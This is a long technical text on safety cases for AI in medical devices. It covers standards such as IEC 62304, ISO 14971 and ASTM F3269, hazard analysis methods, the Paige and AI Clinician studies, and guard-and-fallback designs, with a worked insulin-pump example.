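**Single-fault safety.** IEC 60601-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires equipment to stay free of unacceptable risk when one protective measure is defective or one abnormal condition is present. This requirement compares risk with an acceptable level, not with earlier care.

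The single-fault rule suits broken parts better than wrong predictions. If the pump's model proposes 5 units, engineers can call that the single fault and show that the capping rule deals with it. But a learned model makes some wrong proposals even when nothing has broken. Counting wrong proposals as normal operation would be safer, because the single fault to consider would then be a broken capping rule, and the pump would need a second guard.

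**Software failure as a certainty.** IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the amendment that produced the current version of IEC 62304, sorts software into three safety classes. The class depends on the worst harm the software could contribute to, after counting only the protective measures outside it:

- Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk.
- Class B software can contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, but not of serious injury.
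- Class C software can contribute to an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury.

The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device manufacturers, quotes the accompanying rule: "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1". This has the same effect as leaving *q* out of the calculation. Many readers applied the 2006 wording, which set the probability at 100%, to the whole risk analysis, and this made almost any standalone software look unacceptable. Since 2015 the text has made clear that the assumption applies only when choosing the safety class.

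The pump's model would be Class C if nothing outside the software limited the insulin. A separate hardware limiter could justify a lower class, but a capping rule inside the same software system could not, because it does not count as an outside measure. The IEC also accepts independent software and healthcare procedures as outside measures. The standard therefore gives manufacturers a reason to put protection outside the part they distrust. They can still sell Class C software if they follow a stricter development process.

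The Johner Institute suggests that manufacturers estimating risk can assume a failure probability of at most 1% per use if they develop new software well and test nearly all of its code. This assumption does not apply to a neural network, because a single input can run every line of its code. Testing all the code therefore provides almost no information about the network's mistakes.

These rules are likely to stay in place for some time. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee revising IEC 62304 had received nearly 1,500 comments on its first draft and was about to issue a second. The institute thinks the new edition may not appear until 2029.

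The FDA's closed-loop guidance, which is final but not binding, defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. In one example, a sensor becomes disconnected, so the device continues the drug at a preset level and alerts the user. The device should also tell the user how much drug the patient has received and why the mode changed. The FDA recommends that manufacturers verify the fallback and, where it relies on a person, check that people can respond in time.

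By this definition, the fallback begins only after the device has detected a fault, so it does not protect against a wrong dose that the AI chooses with high confidence. The guidance suggests limits on treatment to address such doses. One possible limit is on the total delivered over time, including what the body has not yet responded to. The pump had no such limit during the hour when it delivered capped overdoses.

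The guidance also describes how a device can leave a patient worse off without breaking down. If a patient's blood pressure starts to fall, the device may keep it steady by giving more and more drug, so the decline can go unnoticed. Without the device, an alarm would have sounded or a nurse would have noticed the need for a higher dose. Like the no-increase requirement, this example compares the device with ordinary care on the same case. But the FDA also weighs a device's benefits against its risks, so the guidance does not rule out design A.

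The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. It asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training and the patients in its data, and to discuss their test plans with the agency.

French railway engineering has a principle called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as an equivalent existing one. "Globally" means that the comparison covers the whole system, so an improvement in one place can make up for a new danger in another. Design A would pass, because 6.98 is less than 10.

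The EU AI Act applies its strictest product rules to AI that serves as a "safety component". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience or performance, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

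The second test concerns failure, but it sets no baseline. In Winther and Fredriksen's example, AI runs only a car's cruise control, and a separate system prevents collisions. The manufacturer could argue that the AI is not a safety component because its failure endangers nobody. The definition does not specify how much credit the manufacturer can take for the collision system, and a regulator might reasonably want proof that the system works before accepting the argument.

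Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. This resembles the no-increase requirement, but Article 15 does not require a fallback or specify how much harm is acceptable when the AI fails.

The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 15, but they allow the European Commission to limit its use where the safety law covering a product protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, and those for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027.

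### Algorithms with predictions

Computer scientists have studied a related mathematical problem. They take an algorithm with a known worst case, give it a prediction that may be wrong, and work out how much a correct prediction improves its performance and how much a wrong one worsens it. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and illustrates it with the rent-or-buy problem.

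A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and does not know how many days the season will last. In hindsight, the best cost is the number of days or 100, whichever is smaller. The ordinary algorithm rents for 99 days and buys on day 100. At worst, the season ends that day and the skier has paid 199 instead of 100, so the algorithm never costs more than twice the best.

Suppose somebody predicts the length of the season. The skier chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. If the prediction is 100 days or more, the skier buys on day 100λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ. The cost is then at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the prediction is exactly right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost however wrong the prediction is. With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 or on day 200.

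| Prediction | Actual season | Best cost | Ordinary algorithm | With the prediction, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 150 days | 100 | 199 | 149 |
| Long, wrong | 50 days | 50 | 50 | 149 |
| Short, correct | 50 days | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short, wrong | 200 days | 100 | 199 | 299 |

A correct prediction improves the guarantee from 2 to 1.5, and a wrong one worsens it to 3. Researchers in this field call such a bounded loss "robustness", but bounding the loss is a weaker requirement than no increase in harm. In the second row's example, the ordinary algorithm costs 50 and the one that trusted the prediction costs 149.

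The skier can bring 1 + 1/λ down to 2 only by setting λ to 1, which gives the ordinary algorithm. Zhao, Tang and colleagues report that when the purchase price is large, no rule without randomness can improve on this trade-off. Any such rule for this problem that improves the guarantee for correct predictions must therefore worsen the guarantee for wrong ones.

Small errors do less harm. With λ = 0.5, the cost is guaranteed to be at most twice the best cost as long as the prediction is off by no more than a quarter of the best cost. If the prediction is 110 days and the season lasts 90, the skier pays 149, about 1.7 times the best cost of 90. This is a reason to treat small and large errors as separate failure modes.

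Tossing a coin to decide whether to follow the prediction or the ordinary algorithm does not solve the problem. If following a bad prediction can do unlimited harm, so can sometimes following it. Similarly, a hospital that uses an AI on a random half of its patients halves the number of AI failures but does not reduce the harm to the patients the AI fails on.

The trade-off is so harsh because the skier cannot return the skis and learns too late that the prediction was wrong. Similarly, an insulin pump cannot take back a dose. If a system can reverse its decisions, or an outside check can reveal the error in time, the system can benefit from the AI without the matching loss. That is a good reason to look for such a check before accepting a bounded loss.

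### Lost benefits and decaying baselines

One objection to the no-increase requirement is that it ignores benefits people lose. With design B, a patient's risk rises from 8 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000 when the AI fails. That is no higher than under ordinary care, but a patient who has come to rely on the AI may still consider it an increase. The objection is stronger when B does not exist, because a regulator who rejects design A then leaves patients with ordinary care, under which 302 more patients per million come to harm than under A.

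A system can also meet the requirement and be useless. If the pump switched from its model to the preset rate at the slightest doubt, its wearers would spend most of the year on that rate. Adelard similarly argue that limiting an AI to safe outputs is not enough to justify using it, because a random number generator held to the same limits would also be safe. The makers must also show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative.

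The requirement therefore works better as a minimum than as the only test. A safety case should also show that the system does less harm than the baseline overall, and it should report how often the AI is unavailable. If a design like A is the only option, its makers can still argue that its benefits justify the risk. They should state that the design fails the no-increase requirement and give the failure rate at which it would become worse than ordinary care.

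The other objection is that a baseline changes over time. Suppose that when a hospital introduces an AI, its staff can take over with harm of 10 in 10,000. Five years later, the figure is 15 because they have lost practice and some of the old equipment has gone. An AI failure that causes harm of 15 still meets the requirement if the baseline is "the present system with the AI switched off", because that baseline has deteriorated along with the fallback. The hospital breaks the requirement if the baseline is the care patients had before the AI, but it will find out only if someone measures the fallback again.

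Baselines can also become too lenient. If better sensors reduce the harm from care without AI to 6, a system that causes harm of 10 when it fails would still pass against the old figure, even though patients could now do better without it. The makers should therefore record the original figure with its date, periodically compare it with the harm from the best care available without AI, and use the lower figure as the limit.

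## Building a clinical safety case, from hazards to argument

A clinical safety case starts with a list of failure modes, which the makers need before they can check the no-increase requirement. The team maps how people receive care and traces what would happen to a patient if each AI output were wrong, late or missing. Then it sets safety requirements, chooses controls, gathers evidence and writes the argument.

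Developers of medical AI often start from the model's scores rather than from hazards. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops with two manufacturers, one with a tool that helps radiologists read mammograms and the other with a model that picks out patients likely to need unplanned care. Both judged safety mostly by performance metrics. The second company, for example, wanted its model to miss no extreme events, such as deaths. The mammogram company found it hard to distinguish a more accurate model from a safer one, though it accepted that safety in the wider system involves more than metrics. Two companies are a small sample, but the habit is understandable because engineers already have the scores. However, scores measure how often the model is wrong, not what happens to the patient when it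 is.

### Mapping the workflow

The map for the insulin pump includes the sensor, model, capping rule, motor and screen. It should also include the wearer, because wearers eat, exercise and sometimes inject extra insulin by hand. Something can go wrong at each of these points.

*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023), which adapts the AMLAS method to medicine, advises teams to include clinicians at this stage. Without them, engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to identify the right hazards in time. A diabetes nurse might know that some pump wearers inject insulin whenever they see a high reading, which a diagram of the pump's electronics would not show.

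### HAZOP, failure mode analysis and STPA

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured way to look for departures from what the designers intended. The method comes from the chemical industry. The team takes each flow on the map and applies guidewords to it, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each one, they ask whether the deviation could occur, what would cause it and whom it could hurt. A variant for computer systems, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), has five guidewords. Applied to the model's proposals, they give:

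- Omission: no proposal arrives.
- Commission: the model sends two proposals in the same five minutes, and the pump delivers both.
- Early: the model sends a proposal before the new glucose reading arrives, so it relies on the old one.
- Late: the proposal arrives after the deadline.
- Incorrect: the proposed dose is too high or too low.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the ways each part can fail and works out the effect on the whole device. In a common version, they score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. An overdose that scores 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection would get 160, and a sticky button that scores 3, 8 and 7 would outrank it with 168. The likelihood score for a learned component is also little more than a guess, and raising it from 2 to 4 would double the result.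 FMEA is more useful for the pump's timer, motor and processor, because engineers know well how they fail. It is weaker at finding harm that occurs while every part works as designed.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with that kind of harm in mind. It treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The hour of capped overdoses is an example of the fourth, because the controller continues the command "deliver more than the preset rate" too long.

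The team then asks why the controller might do this, and often finds that the controller's model of the process is incomplete. Here, the pump does not track insulin that has yet to take effect.

A HAZOP team could have found the same hazard by applying the guide word "more" to an hour's insulin rather than a single dose. Which quantities a team examines probably matters more than which method it uses. The healthcare guidance says a team may need more than one technique. Its list includes structured "what if" questions and a method for modelling how people and technology affect each other.

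### From failures to requirements and controls

The pump's makers would do this work under ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. It requires them to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, check that the controls work, and judge the risk that remains. It leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable and to justify that decision. It also ranks controls, with safer design first, then protective measures in the device, then warnings and training.

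Makers who use the standard often split the probability of harm into the chance that a failure exposes somebody to danger and the chance that the danger then injures them. For the model's errors, they can set the first chance to 1, in the spirit of the IEC's rule for classifying software, and focus on reducing the second. The table assumes that each failure has already happened.

| Failure | How it could harm the wearer | Safety requirement | Control |
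|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals too high | Extra insulin builds up and causes low glucose | The pump never gets more than 0.5 units ahead of the preset rate | Running-total rule |
| Proposals too low | Glucose climbs for hours, and acids can build up dangerously in the blood | The pump never falls more than 0.5 units behind the preset rate | Running-total rule |
| Proposal late or missing | The wearer misses a dose or gets two close together | The pump delivers one dose every five minutes | A timer that triggers the preset dose at the deadline and discards late proposals |
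| Frozen sensor reading | The model keeps treating high glucose that has already come down | The pump uses the model only with readings less than ten minutes old | Time-stamp check, alarm and return to the preset rate |
| Correct dose, misread screen | The wearer injects a dose that the pump has already given | Wearers understand that the displayed dose needs no action | The words "already delivered" on the screen, after trials with wearers |

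The new running-total rule compares all the insulin the pump has delivered since a doctor last set the preset rate with what that rate would have delivered. In the hour of capped overdoses, it would allow doses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 units and then hold the pump at 0.1. The wearer would receive 1.7 units instead of 3.6, and glucose would fall from 7.0 mmol/L to 6.0 instead of 2.2.

A limit of 0.5 extra units in every four hours would repeat the single-dose mistake on a longer timescale, because it would allow 3 extra units a day, enough to lower glucose by 6 mmol/L.

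The rule makes the model less useful, because it can now move the wearer's glucose by only about 1 mmol/L in either direction. Wearers still have to request insulin for meals themselves, and if their needs change, a doctor has to change the preset rate.

### An argument that survives a wrong dose

The pump's original claim failed because capped doses could add up. The new top claim is that, whatever doses the model proposes, the wearer's glucose will be at most 1 mmol/L lower than it would have been at the preset rate. Four lower claims support it.

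| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every automatic dose passes through the running-total rule, and the model cannot alter or bypass the rule | Design review, and tests in which engineers try to bypass it |
| The rule never lets the pump get more than 0.5 units ahead | Mathematical proof and code review |
| The motor delivers the dose that the rule allows | Measurements of the delivered volume |
| An extra 0.5 units lowers this wearer's glucose by at most 1 mmol/L | Clinical measurements on the wearer |

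To prove this, let *E* be the number of units the pump is ahead of the preset rate. The rule limits the next dose to 0.6 − *E*. The preset rate would have delivered 0.1 in the same five minutes, so after the dose the pump is ahead by at most *E* + (0.6 − *E*) − 0.1 = 0.5. If *E* starts at zero, it can never exceed 0.5, however long the model keeps proposing too much.

If all four lower claims are true, the top claim must be true. None of the four depends on how often the model is right, so the argument would still hold if the model proposed 5 units every five minutes for a year.

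The makers would also want to claim that the model keeps wearers in the healthy range for more of the day than the preset rate does. That claim depends on the model being right, so it belongs in a separate branch. If it is false, the wearer loses the benefit of the AI but is still protected.

The top claim does not yet meet the no-increase requirement. A wearer whose glucose would have dipped to 4.5 on the preset rate could now reach 3.5, which doctors count as low. The makers could state a small allowed increase in harm or tighten the design. For example, if glucose falls below 6.0, the pump could stop delivering insulin until the total delivered is no more than the preset rate would have given, which takes at most five doses, or 25 minutes. This would remove the surplus but not the whole risk, because the surplus insulin may lower glucose before the pause takes effect. The pause also depends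 on the same sensor as the model, so a sensor that reads too high could make both fail.

### What the NHS standards require

England has two further standards for health IT. DCB0129, *Clinical risk management: its application in the manufacture of health IT systems* (NHS England, 2018), applies to manufacturers. DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. Neither covers the pump, because software embedded in a physical device is outside their scope (Shahidipour, 2026, *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*). The standards would apply if a hospital ran the dosing model as part of its electronic prescribing system.

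Under DCB0129, the maker appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional. The maker keeps a log of hazards, reduces the risks to an acceptable level and writes a clinical safety case report. It gives the hospital the report and any controls the hospital must carry out itself. Under DCB0160, the hospital then assesses the risks of using the product locally, including those from changes to workflow, staff training and connections to other systems.

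ISO 14971 does not replace either NHS standard. It applies mainly to manufacturers, who must disclose the remaining risks but can keep the rest of their risk file private. But it covers harm to users and others as well as patients, while the NHS standards cover only patients. Shahidipour advises manufacturers to reuse their ISO work and fill the gaps.

The current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England describes them as mandatory, but health and care bodies are still legally required only to "have regard to" them, according to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards and allowed that duty to be extended to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

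A public consultation on the standards closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England asked whether its guidance should extend to AI, whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements and whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. Eleven focus groups had already supported keeping the standards mandatory, but found current enforcement insufficient and identified AI as a critical gap. For now, both standards aim at acceptable risk, so a hospital can comply without comparing an AI failure with the care it gave before introducing the AI.

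### Paige's prostate cancer system

Three NHS trusts tried out an AI system from the company Paige that helps pathologists examine prostate biopsies. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) presents a hazard analysis of the system in use, drawing on one of the hospitals. The team that carried out the analysis included clinicians, safety engineers and two people who worked for Paige at some point.

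The laboratory scans slides of tissue, and a learned model classifies each slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, the model marks the spot most likely to be cancer and maps all the suspicious tissue. A second model then grades the cancer. The pathologist sees these results only after clicking a button, and makes the final diagnosis.

Mapping the workflow revealed a hazard that had little to do with AI. To keep patients' identities from Paige's software, the hospital removed them before sending the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards. A mismatch could give one patient another's result. The hospital's IT staff reduced this risk with a unique link to each patient's results. The other two hospitals connected the system differently, and one uploaded its images to the cloud every day. The manufacturer would have had difficulty covering all three hospitals with a single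 analysis for all its customers.

The team applied the SHARD guidewords and listed eight hazards:

- The AI misses cancer on a slide.
- It reports cancer on a benign slide.
- It correctly flags a slide but points to benign tissue.
- Its map marks too little of the cancer.
- Its map marks benign tissue as well as the cancer.
- Its map marks only benign tissue.
- Its grade differs from the pathologist's.
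- Its output arrives late.

The team then considered how these failures could affect patients. At this hospital, each biopsy sample provides three sections of tissue on two slides, and a patient usually has several samples. The AI can therefore miss cancer on one slide without changing the diagnosis. If both the AI and the pathologist miss it on every slide, the patient may go home untreated. The team gave missed cancer the highest severity, "death or permanent harm", but a low probability, which made the overall risk moderate. It rated the severity of late output as negligible because pathologists can work without the AI.

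Some of the hazards occurred during the trial. In one patient, the AI reported cancer on a benign slide, though the patient had cancer elsewhere. In another, it pointed to benign tissue while its map correctly marked a nearby tumour. In a third, it gave a Gleason score (a measure of how aggressive the cancer looks) of 8, while the pathologist gave 7. Jia and colleagues had too little operational data to calculate how often such errors occur.

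The top claim of their argument is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the system. All the claims at the bottom are marked with the hollow diamond for "undeveloped", because the wider evaluation and the hospital's safety team had not yet provided the evidence. The paper therefore provides a structure for a safety case more than a finished one. Its controls differ in how they depend on the AI.

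| Control | Does it work when the AI is wrong? |
|---|---|
| Testing and clinical validation of the models | No, because it only makes errors less likely |
| The tissue map, as a check on the pointer | Only if the map is right, and both come from the same model |
| The unique link to each patient's results | Yes, because it is ordinary software |
| Extra laboratory stains for doubtful tissue | Yes, if the pathologist orders them |
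| The pathologist's own judgement, with training and instructions | Yes, if the pathologist disagrees with the AI |
| Reporting without the AI when output is late or missing | Yes |

Protection against a missed cancer therefore depends heavily on the pathologist, and ISO 14971 ranks training and instructions as the weakest type of control. Jia and colleagues did not measure how well pathologists catch the AI's mistakes, and they expected future studies to lack a robust baseline for decisions made without AI. The safety argument for late output is convincing because the hospital still has its earlier procedure, but it remains unknown whether wrong output leaves patients no worse off than before.

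### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician study instead tried to make the sepsis model's own decisions safer. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous scenarios, in which an intensive care patient gets far too much or too little intravenous fluid or vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). They then searched for these scenarios in 984,269 decision points from past hospital records.

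| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B. Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C. Blood pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| D. Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

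Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe recommendations than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant.

The AI had been trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward if a patient in the records survived for 90 days and a penalty if the patient died. Festor and colleagues retrained it with an added penalty of 30 points for each decision that matched a hazardous scenario. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI recommended 20,079 and the retrained AI recommended 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made. These totals come from the data used for training, so they do not show how the model would behave with new patients.

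The retrained policy also had an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the clinicians. The researchers concluded that they had improved safety without substantially impairing performance. This is plausible, but the scores only weakly support it. The retrained policy's score includes the penalties, so it is not directly comparable with the original's, and researchers cannot reliably tell from old records what would have happened to patients under a different treatment.

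The clinicians' figures also raise doubts about the label "unsafe". Clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, so some of those decisions were probably deliberate. In scenario A, the untreated patients tended to be less ill by other measures, and Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated the low pressure for that reason. Some patients near the end of life probably also remained in the data. A 12% reduction in decisions labelled unsafe therefore can't be read as an equal reduction in harm.

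All the results so far concern how often the AI is right. The penalty makes dangerous recommendations less likely but does not rule them out, and the retrained model still made 88 for every 100 made by clinicians. Only the clinician's freedom to reject the AI's advice would still protect patients when the AI is wrong, and the study did not test it.

The lower total also does not show that the no-increase requirement is met, because it does not compare outcomes case by case. Some of the 18,929 unsafe recommendations may concern patients whom clinicians treated safely. A safety case would need to count those patients separately and show what protects them.

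### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Leveson criticises safety cases because people who have to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. She argues that analysts should instead look for ways in which the system could be unsafe. The best-known example comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the Nimrod accident, which killed 14 servicemen. The people preparing the safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the project went ahead as if the work were complete.

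The Paige study gives a smaller example of how expectations can affect a rating. In an earlier study, a pathologist had correctly diagnosed cancer on a slide. The AI also detected cancer but pointed to benign tissue, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign. Jia and colleagues report this case but rate the severity of a misplaced pointer as negligible, because the tissue map now provides another check and nobody had missed a cancer this way during the deployment. They add that the rating would have to change if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide. A more cautious team might have kept the severity rating higher until it had evidence that pathologists keep searching.

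Habli and colleagues reply that a safety case should be a way of thinking about safety, not just a document. That is reasonable, but an organisation can easily claim to have the right attitude. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to search for defeaters is more practical, because it gives reviewers a specific task and leaves a record that others can check.

The pump's new argument has at least two defeaters. One is that the running total, which the proof assumes is correct, could be wrong. If changing the battery reset the total to zero, each change could allow another 0.5 units of insulin, and three changes could lower glucose by a further 3 mmol/L. The makers could keep the total in permanent memory and test the pump by cutting its power when that is most likely to corrupt the total.

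The other defeater concerns the clinical measurements. Suppose the doctor measured the effect of insulin while the wearer was resting, but exercise raises it from 2 to 3 mmol/L per unit. An extra 0.5 units would then lower glucose by 1.5 mmol/L, and the top claim would be false. The makers would also have to measure the effect during exercise, then either weaken the claim or reduce the limit from 0.5 to 0.33 units.

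Searching for defeaters can become a formality too, if authors list only doubts they can already answer. It helps to give the search to someone who did not write the argument and has the authority to delay the product. Even then, reviewers can find only the problems they think of, and somebody has to decide when to stop looking.

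## Guards and fallbacks around an untrusted AI component

The insulin pump's running-total rule and preset rate follow a type of design that engineers also use in fighter jets and nuclear plants. A complex component does the work most of the time, a simpler part watches for danger, and an even simpler behaviour takes over when danger gets close. The makers can then leave the AI out of most of the safety argument, but only if the takeover happens early enough.

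### The basic loop

The system repeats these steps, many times a second in an aircraft or every five minutes in the pump:

1. Sensors measure the state of the system, such as altitude or blood glucose.
2. The AI proposes an action.
3. The guard checks the proposal, the state of the system or both.
4. If the check passes, the action goes ahead. If not, the guard replaces the action with a safe one or hands control to the fallback.
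5. If the fallback has control, the guard decides when the AI can have it back.

The guard has to check whether the system can stay safe, as well as whether it is safe now. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. This example comes from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, which separates states that break no rule from the smaller set of states in which the system can still avoid breaking one. The guard has to keep the system in that smaller set. A car moving at speed *v* and braking at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so at 20 metres per second with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the guard must brake at least 25 metres from the wall. If it takes half a second to notice the wall and apply the brakes, it needs another 10 metres.

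Engineers can have the guard check the actions the AI proposes or monitor what happens to the system. Checking proposals stops a bad action before it has any effect, but the guard needs a rule for what counts as bad, and it will reject some good actions that break the rule. Winther and Fredriksen point out that monitoring the system gives the AI the most freedom, because the guard can wait until the last possible moment to intervene, and that many systems change slowly enough to allow this. Slow change alone is not enough for the insulin pump, because its glucose sensor cannot measure insulin that has not yet acted.

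The system also needs a rule for when to return control to the AI. If the guard hands back control as soon as the danger passes, the AI may cause the same danger again, and the system can switch rapidly between the AI and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues say this switching may wear out moving parts. They describe "latched" designs, which avoid it by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a human operator deciding to switch back. The safest choice for the pump would be to keep the model off until someone has found out what went wrong, but then every false alarm could leave the wearer without the model's better glucose control for days.

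### Simplex, safety bags and run-time assurance

These three terms overlap, and authors don't always use them in the same way.

The Simplex architecture has a high-performance controller, a simpler high-assurance controller and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The name dates from a 1998 paper on upgrading control software safely while it is running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the high-assurance controller does not have to do the same job as the high-performance one. For example, a delivery robot's fallback can be to stop.

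Engineers have since relaxed two features of Simplex. In the traditional version, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets a neural controller regain control and retrains it on the mistakes that led to the switch, with an artificial pancreas as one case study. The traditional version also requires a proof, before use, that the baseline controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks while the system is running. The system always holds a plan that has passed the check, and follows it to a safe state if the controllers produce no new plan that passes. Even the baseline controller can then be a neural network, but the safety case depends entirely on the checker and its model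 of the world.

"Safety bag" is a looser term, which Winther and Fredriksen use for any architecture that can stop an AI failure from putting the system in a hazardous state, whether the guard switches controllers, blocks a command or shuts something down.

Run-time assurance is the broadest category. It includes Simplex, guards that adjust a command slightly instead of switching to another controller, and systems where the untrusted component is a human pilot. The standards organisation ASTM published the first edition of F3269, its aviation standard on run-time assurance, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the usual practice of examining a function's design and code before approving it.

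The standard's architecture has a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager that checks incoming data. Engineers who worked on the revision explain its main requirements in a paper (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, *ASTM F3269*). For every condition in which the AI is meant to operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the makers must add it or forbid the AI to operate in that condition. For example, if the only recovery manoeuvre needs 300 metres of height, the AI may not fly the aircraft below 300 metres.

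The guard and the recovery function also need the level of assurance that the AI's job would have required. If a failure of the autopilot could destroy the aircraft, its guard has to meet the strictest standard for aircraft software. The approach still requires strict assurance, but for parts that are simple enough to pass. Most of that work remains valid when the AI changes, so a company can retrain the AI without repeating the whole approval. This is a large advantage over testing the model itself, which has to start again with each new version.

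### Adding AI to a system that already works

Winther and Fredriksen set out two situations in which a company adds AI to an existing, conventionally controlled system.

In the easier situation, an independent safety function stays in place, so the only addition the safety argument needs is that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with that function. In each cycle, the monitor selects either the AI or the old controller to run the next cycle.

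Winther and Fredriksen add that the AI could continue learning during operation, because the safety argument treats it as a black box. Adelard is more cautious and would limit continuous learning to applications that can tolerate anything the AI might learn to do. An independent safety function could satisfy both, as long as the company monitors how often that function has to act, because the frequency can change as the AI changes.

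In the harder situation, the old controller has been keeping the system safe by itself. The company then has to prove all three claims that replace an independent safety function: that the monitor detects problems and hands over control in time, that the old controller can recover the system, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old controller.

The pump is in this harder situation because it has no separate device that limits insulin, and each claim can fail for it. A monitor that measures only glucose may react too late. The preset rate has a good record, but only with wearers who had no surplus insulin in their bodies. After an hour of capped overdoses, going back to the preset rate does not remove the surplus. An old controller's years of safe service may therefore be little evidence that it can recover from a state that only an AI would create.

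Winther and Fredriksen say that engineers already know how to show that nothing can disable the old controller, though the task is not trivial. If the model, the running-total rule and the timer share a processor, a model stuck in a long calculation could prevent the rule and the timer from running. The makers could put the model on a separate chip and design the pump to deliver the preset rate unless it receives a valid proposal that the rule has approved.

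### The timing condition

A guard can be correct and still be useless if it acts too late. For the takeover to work,

*T*(harm) > *T*(detection) + *T*(switching) + *T*(recovery).

*T*(harm) is the time from the AI's first wrong action until somebody comes to harm if nothing intervenes. *T*(recovery) is how long before that harm the fallback must take over to prevent it. All four times have to be worst-case values, because a guard that is fast on average will sometimes be slow.

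To apply this to the pump, suppose that the preset rate would hold the wearer's glucose at 7.0 mmol/L, and that the model starts to propose 0.3 units every five minutes instead of 0.1. The pump has only the old capping rule and a guard that withdraws the model when glucose falls below 5.0. Each dose takes effect evenly over four hours, and harm begins when glucose falls below 3.0. (These numbers are fictional, and real insulin acts less evenly.)

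| Minutes since the first excess dose | Extra insulin so far | Glucose (mmol/L) | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 units | 6.5 | Last chance for a return to the preset rate to prevent harm |
| 90 | 3.6 units | 5.6 | Last chance for stopping all insulin to prevent harm |
| 110 | 4.4 units | 4.9 | The guard detects the problem |
| 155 | 6.2 units | 2.9 | Harm, if nothing intervenes |

The guard reacts at 110 minutes and harm begins at 155, which leaves 45 minutes for the fallback to work. Even stopping all insulin needs a head start of 65 minutes, so detection and recovery together take 175 minutes and the condition fails. The insulin already delivered still brings glucose below 3.0, only 20 minutes later than if the pump had done nothing. Returning to the preset rate needs a head start of 105 minutes, so the condition fails by an hour.

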